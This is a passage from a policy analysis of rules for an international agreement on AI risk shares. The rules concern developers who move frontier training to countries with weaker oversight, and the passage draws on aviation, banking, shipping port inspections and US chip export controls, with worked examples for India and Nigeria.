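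Aviation offers a closer model than nuclear inspection, which mainly checks that nobody diverts material to weapons, not that operators run reactors safely. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. Nigeria passed in 2010. The agency downgraded India in January 2014, partly because India had too few inspectors, and restored its rating in April 2015 after India hired more.

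### A surcharge for weak oversight

The agreement could instead let any country host, but charge more of its share where oversight is weak:

debit = r × (1 + σ)

If the assessors have already raised the project's assessed risk, r, because local inspection is poor, adding a surcharge, σ, for the same weakness would count it twice. The surcharge should cover the remaining uncertainty about the risk, since assessors have less evidence when the regulator receives few incident reports.

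With a surcharge of 50%, the project would use 3% of the ceiling in India, leaving India room for five such projects instead of eight. With a surcharge of 100%, it would use 4% in Nigeria, more than Nigeria's share of 2.9%. Nigeria could not host the project with any surcharge above 46%, while India could still host it with a surcharge of almost 800%. A surcharge therefore protects the ceiling, but it would not keep a badly supervised project out of a very populous country.

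The surcharge would give India a strong reason to improve, because removing it would free one percentage point per project, worth $1 billion a year at the price assumed earlier. The inspectors would cost about $50 million.

Bank regulators have used a similar surcharge. Under rules from 1996, a bank could estimate its possible trading losses with its own model, but had to hold at least three times that amount in capital. The multiple rose to four if actual losses exceeded the model's daily forecast on ten or more of 250 trading days. Many banks' models still badly understated their losses in the financial crisis of 2007–08. AI regulators would have a harder task, because they may never be able to check an estimate of catastrophic risk against actual outcomes, as bank regulators can do with trading losses every day. They would have to rely on near misses, which companies can hide.

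### Debits for both home and host

If the project counted only against India's share, the US government would have little reason to keep watching it. Counting it against both countries' shares would give each a reason to do so. A possible legal basis comes from Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), who argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even while the probability is uncertain. They derive this duty from the right to life and the precautionary principle, whose exact legal content lawyers still dispute. If the argument is right, a home state could not escape this duty by sending a developer abroad.

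Two governments can oversee one project, as they do for some space launches. Rocket Lab, a company based in California, launches rockets from New Zealand and needs permission from both the US and New Zealand governments. Under a 1972 convention, the state that arranges a launch and the state that provides the site are both liable for damage, and a victim can claim the full amount from either.

The AI developer is leaving because its home share is full. If the agreement counted the full 2% against both countries, or half against each, the United States would not have enough room and the developer could not move. A split of 90% to the host and 10% to the home state would just fit, with 1.8% for India and 0.2% for the United States.

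A tenth may be too little to hold the US government's attention. The agreement could raise it to half after a serious incident, which would take the US total to 5% and force the government to close a project, make one safer or buy more share. But this would also give American officials a reason to conceal incidents.

### Local operations and answerable staff

A rule could also require the developer to do substantial work in the host country and to employ senior people there who are subject to that country's courts. This resembles the "real economic link" that European judges allowed countries to require of fishing boats, but the rule should focus more on control over the project than on money spent locally.

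Since 2021, India has required social media platforms with more than five million Indian users to appoint a compliance officer who lives in India and can face prosecution if the company breaks the rules. Twitter first gave the job to a contract worker, and appointed a permanent employee only after the Delhi High Court objected. An AI developer could likewise give a local manager a senior title but no control over the chips. Inspectors could check whether the manager has control by ordering them to pause a training run and timing how long it takes.

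Real local staff create a different problem, because a government can pressure them for its own purposes. Nigeria blocked Twitter in June 2021, days after the company deleted a post by the president. It lifted the block seven months later, when Twitter agreed to set up a local company and appoint a representative. A government could similarly pressure an AI developer's local staff to make a project safer, but also to hand over the model weights.

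### A shared site with joint inspectors

Several countries could pool their shares at one site and inspect it together. For example, Nigeria, which has no body that can test frontier models, could join with the United Kingdom, which has the testers but too small a share. Together they would hold 3.8% of the ceiling, enough for the project. A treaty would have to give British inspectors legal powers in Nigeria.

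Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands made a similar arrangement for uranium enrichment in 1970. Their joint company, Urenco, still operates under a committee of the three governments, with international inspectors at its plants. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, stole Urenco's centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them to build nuclear weapons.

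Sharing a site gives more people a chance to steal from it. It can also slow an emergency decision if all the governments have to agree. The treaty could let any member stop the project and require a majority to restart it, although one member might then use a stoppage to win an unrelated dispute.

### The example in India and Nigeria

The next table shows the effect of each rule separately and then of all five together, assuming that the United Kingdom is the partner at the shared site and that joint inspection halves the surcharge, to 25% in India and 50% in Nigeria.

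| Rule | India (share 17.8%) | Nigeria (share 2.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | May host after passing; uses 2% | May host after passing; uses 2% |
| Surcharge | May host; uses 3% | May not host; would need 4% |
| Home and host debits | May host; uses 1.8%, plus 0.2% of the US share | May host; uses 1.8%, plus 0.2% of the US share |
| Local operations and staff | May host once they are in place; uses 2% | May host once they are in place; uses 2% |
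| Shared site | May host; uses 2% of a joint 18.6% | May host; uses 2% of a joint 3.8% |
| All five | May host after passing; uses 2.3%, plus 0.2% of the US share | May host after passing; uses 2.7%, plus 0.2% of the US share |

Neither country would pass an assessment today, because neither has given a regulator the power to halt frontier training. India could probably pass sooner, since it already has an AI Safety Institute and a large technology workforce.

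The surcharge alone would exclude Nigeria, but the full set of rules does not, because joint inspection reduces the debit to 2.7%, which fits within Nigeria's own share. Nigeria would therefore need Britain's inspectors but not the additional share that Britain's population would provide. The developer could choose only one of the two countries, and no other American project could follow until the US share had room again.

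### What port inspections did for ships

Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, which accept ships with foreign owners. Critics call these registers flags of convenience. The country of registration is responsible for a ship's safety, but the countries where it docks can also inspect it. In 1982, fourteen European countries agreed to inspect visiting ships whatever their flag, a practice called port state control. Inspectors can hold a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it, and ban repeat offenders.

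In 2025 the members of this agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, carried out 16,474 inspections and found faults in 60% of them, according to Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They detained ships 688 times and banned 19. They also rank flags by their records over three years. A flag with N inspections reaches the white list, the best of three categories, if its detentions stay within about

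0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

The formula requires a detention rate far enough below 7% that luck is unlikely to explain it. Panama's limit for 2023 to 2025 was 369 detentions, and it had 338. A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and the flag state has been audited by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The audit is another working example of an outside body assessing a regulator.

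Flags of convenience once had clearly worse safety records than other registers. *Flag states and safety* (2002) found higher casualty rates under these flags from 1997 to 1999. Rates varied widely among them, and the newer, faster-growing registers tended to have the highest.

Several open registers have since improved. Cyprus worked for decades to get off the black list and is now on the white list, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cypriot flag now 8th most trustworthy in world of shipping* (2023). Malta reached the grey list in 2004 and the white list a year later, according to The Malta Independent (2009). The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"* reports that Panama returned to the white list in July 2026 after removing poor ships from its register. Liberia and the Marshall Islands are also on the white list. None of the five largest open registers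 has more than one negative mark on the 19 criteria in a table described in MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), though a shipowners' association compiles the table.

Port inspections cannot be credited with all of the improvement, because ships and international rules changed over the same period. Detentions also reflect faults that inspectors find, not accidents. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (2007) tested the link between inspections and accidents directly, using 183,819 inspections over six years. It found a measurable effect on the probability of very serious casualties, but not on that of less serious ones.

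Many dangerous ships still escape safety controls. The shipping newspaper TradeWinds reports a study which found that more than 70% of the vessels in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected in port that year. Inspectors detained ships under Cameroon's flag in 32% of inspections between 2023 and 2025, so some owners have evidently found registers with lower standards. The Paris MoU also warns of ships that use false flags or pass through its members' waters without calling at a port.

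The AI equivalent of a port would be a country that a developer needs as a market for its models or as a supplier of chips. Such countries could inspect the developer's training sites wherever they were and share the results. A developer that refused inspection would lose customers or its next delivery of chips.

Inspectors can examine a ship and its crew in port, but a model reaches its customers without its data centre. Inspectors would have to travel to India to see the data centre, and India would have to let them in before the model went on sale. Checks tied to sales would miss a model that a company used only internally, so chip deliveries would be a better checkpoint.

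AI regulators could not rank host countries by their track records. Inspectors detained one Indian-flagged ship in 45 inspections, a lower rate than for Liberian-flagged ships, but India's flag is still on the grey list because 45 inspections are too few to establish a good record. A country with three AI projects would take decades to build a meaningful record.

### Security terms on chip exports

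The United States already attaches conditions to chip access, most visibly in the UAE. When the two governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, the UAE promised strict measures to keep the technology from being diverted. The two countries would also tighten identity checks on customers and reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

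*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out the current terms for the UAE. In July 2026 the Commerce Department removed the UAE from two groups of countries that face tighter export rules, but kept a licence requirement for advanced chips. Emirati government agencies, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, can receive the chips there without a licence. Other companies can apply for the same treatment, and the department considers their record of complying with export rules. An American export control officer in the UAE works with local authorities to monitor the trade.

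These terms control who gets the chips and who uses them. They do not require a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, report incidents or stop a training run. An approved company could run a reckless project without breaking them. They still have some safety value because they make it harder for someone less careful to get chips.

Other American chip rules have the same emphasis. The terms for sales to China, published in the Federal Register, require buyers to screen their customers and block unauthorised remote access. The November 2026 rule added five countries because the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

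That rule shows how closely a government can regulate the use of a data centre abroad. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a site, counted together with any linked sites, will provide Chinese companies with more computing than a set threshold. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100 chips, based on Morrison Foerster's figure, which is a tiny part of a frontier site.

The US government could use the same power to require incident reports and access for safety inspectors. A broader rule, issued in January 2025, offered chips to destinations that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The government never enforced that rule and repealed most of it, including a control on exports of model weights, in November 2026.

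Export licensing gives the US government the least leverage over American developers working abroad, the case considered here. American companies have exemptions in the UAE and the five newly listed countries, and exporters generally need no licence to send them chips in India or Nigeria. The US government would have to create a licence requirement for its own developers before it could attach safety terms. It could also withdraw the chips over a trade dispute, so a host country would have to accept the effects of American foreign policy as well as American safety rules.

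### Whether oversight tests would take back what equal shares promised

India or Nigeria might object that rich countries were giving them a share and then forbidding them to use it. Rich states would probably write the test and employ most of the experts who could judge it. They would also gain when a country failed, because a country barred from hosting could only sell its share, mainly to rich states. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn more broadly in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that safety requirements could perpetuate old inequities, and that restrictions on AI exports could divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots".

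A country that failed the test would still keep its share. If the agreement allowed trade, Nigeria could sell its share for $2.9 billion a year, at $1 billion per percentage point, while it built up a regulator. An equal share would not entitle a country to create more risk than the accounts show. People in Nigeria also have an interest in a test that keeps badly supervised projects from starting, because they too would suffer in a global catastrophe.

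The answer to India's objection depends on how good the test is. The assessors would have to be independent of governments that buy shares or compete to host projects, and publish their criteria and reasons so that a country could appeal. They would also have to apply the same test to countries that already have developers, because India's objection would be correct if the United States and China exempted themselves. American officials have no ordinary legal power to stop a dangerous training run, so an honest assessor would fail the United States too, and probably suspend the use of its share until Congress acted.

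A country would also need money to set up its regulator. Developers' fees could eventually fund it, but the country would receive none until it hosted a project, and it could not host one without a regulator. Someone else would therefore have to pay at first. On the earlier assumptions, two years' salaries for 250 specialists would cost about $100 million, which is less than the Montreal Protocol's fund agreed to pay China to close its CFC plants. A levy on existing projects could cover this.

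Deadlines would keep assessors from blocking a country by delay. Assessors might have a year to decide, and would have to tell a country that failed what to fix and when it could try again. India regained its aviation rating in about 14 months, so a prompt second attempt is realistic. Passing a country automatically when assessors missed their deadline would be dangerous, but the country could start with a jointly inspected site. Passes should also expire, as the chip approvals for G42 and Core42 will in April 2027 unless the US government renews them.

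A country that passed would still need chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections, and developing countries have complained for decades that exporters withhold that technology. An AI agreement could avoid the same grievance by requiring the countries that control the chips to allow sales to any host that passes.
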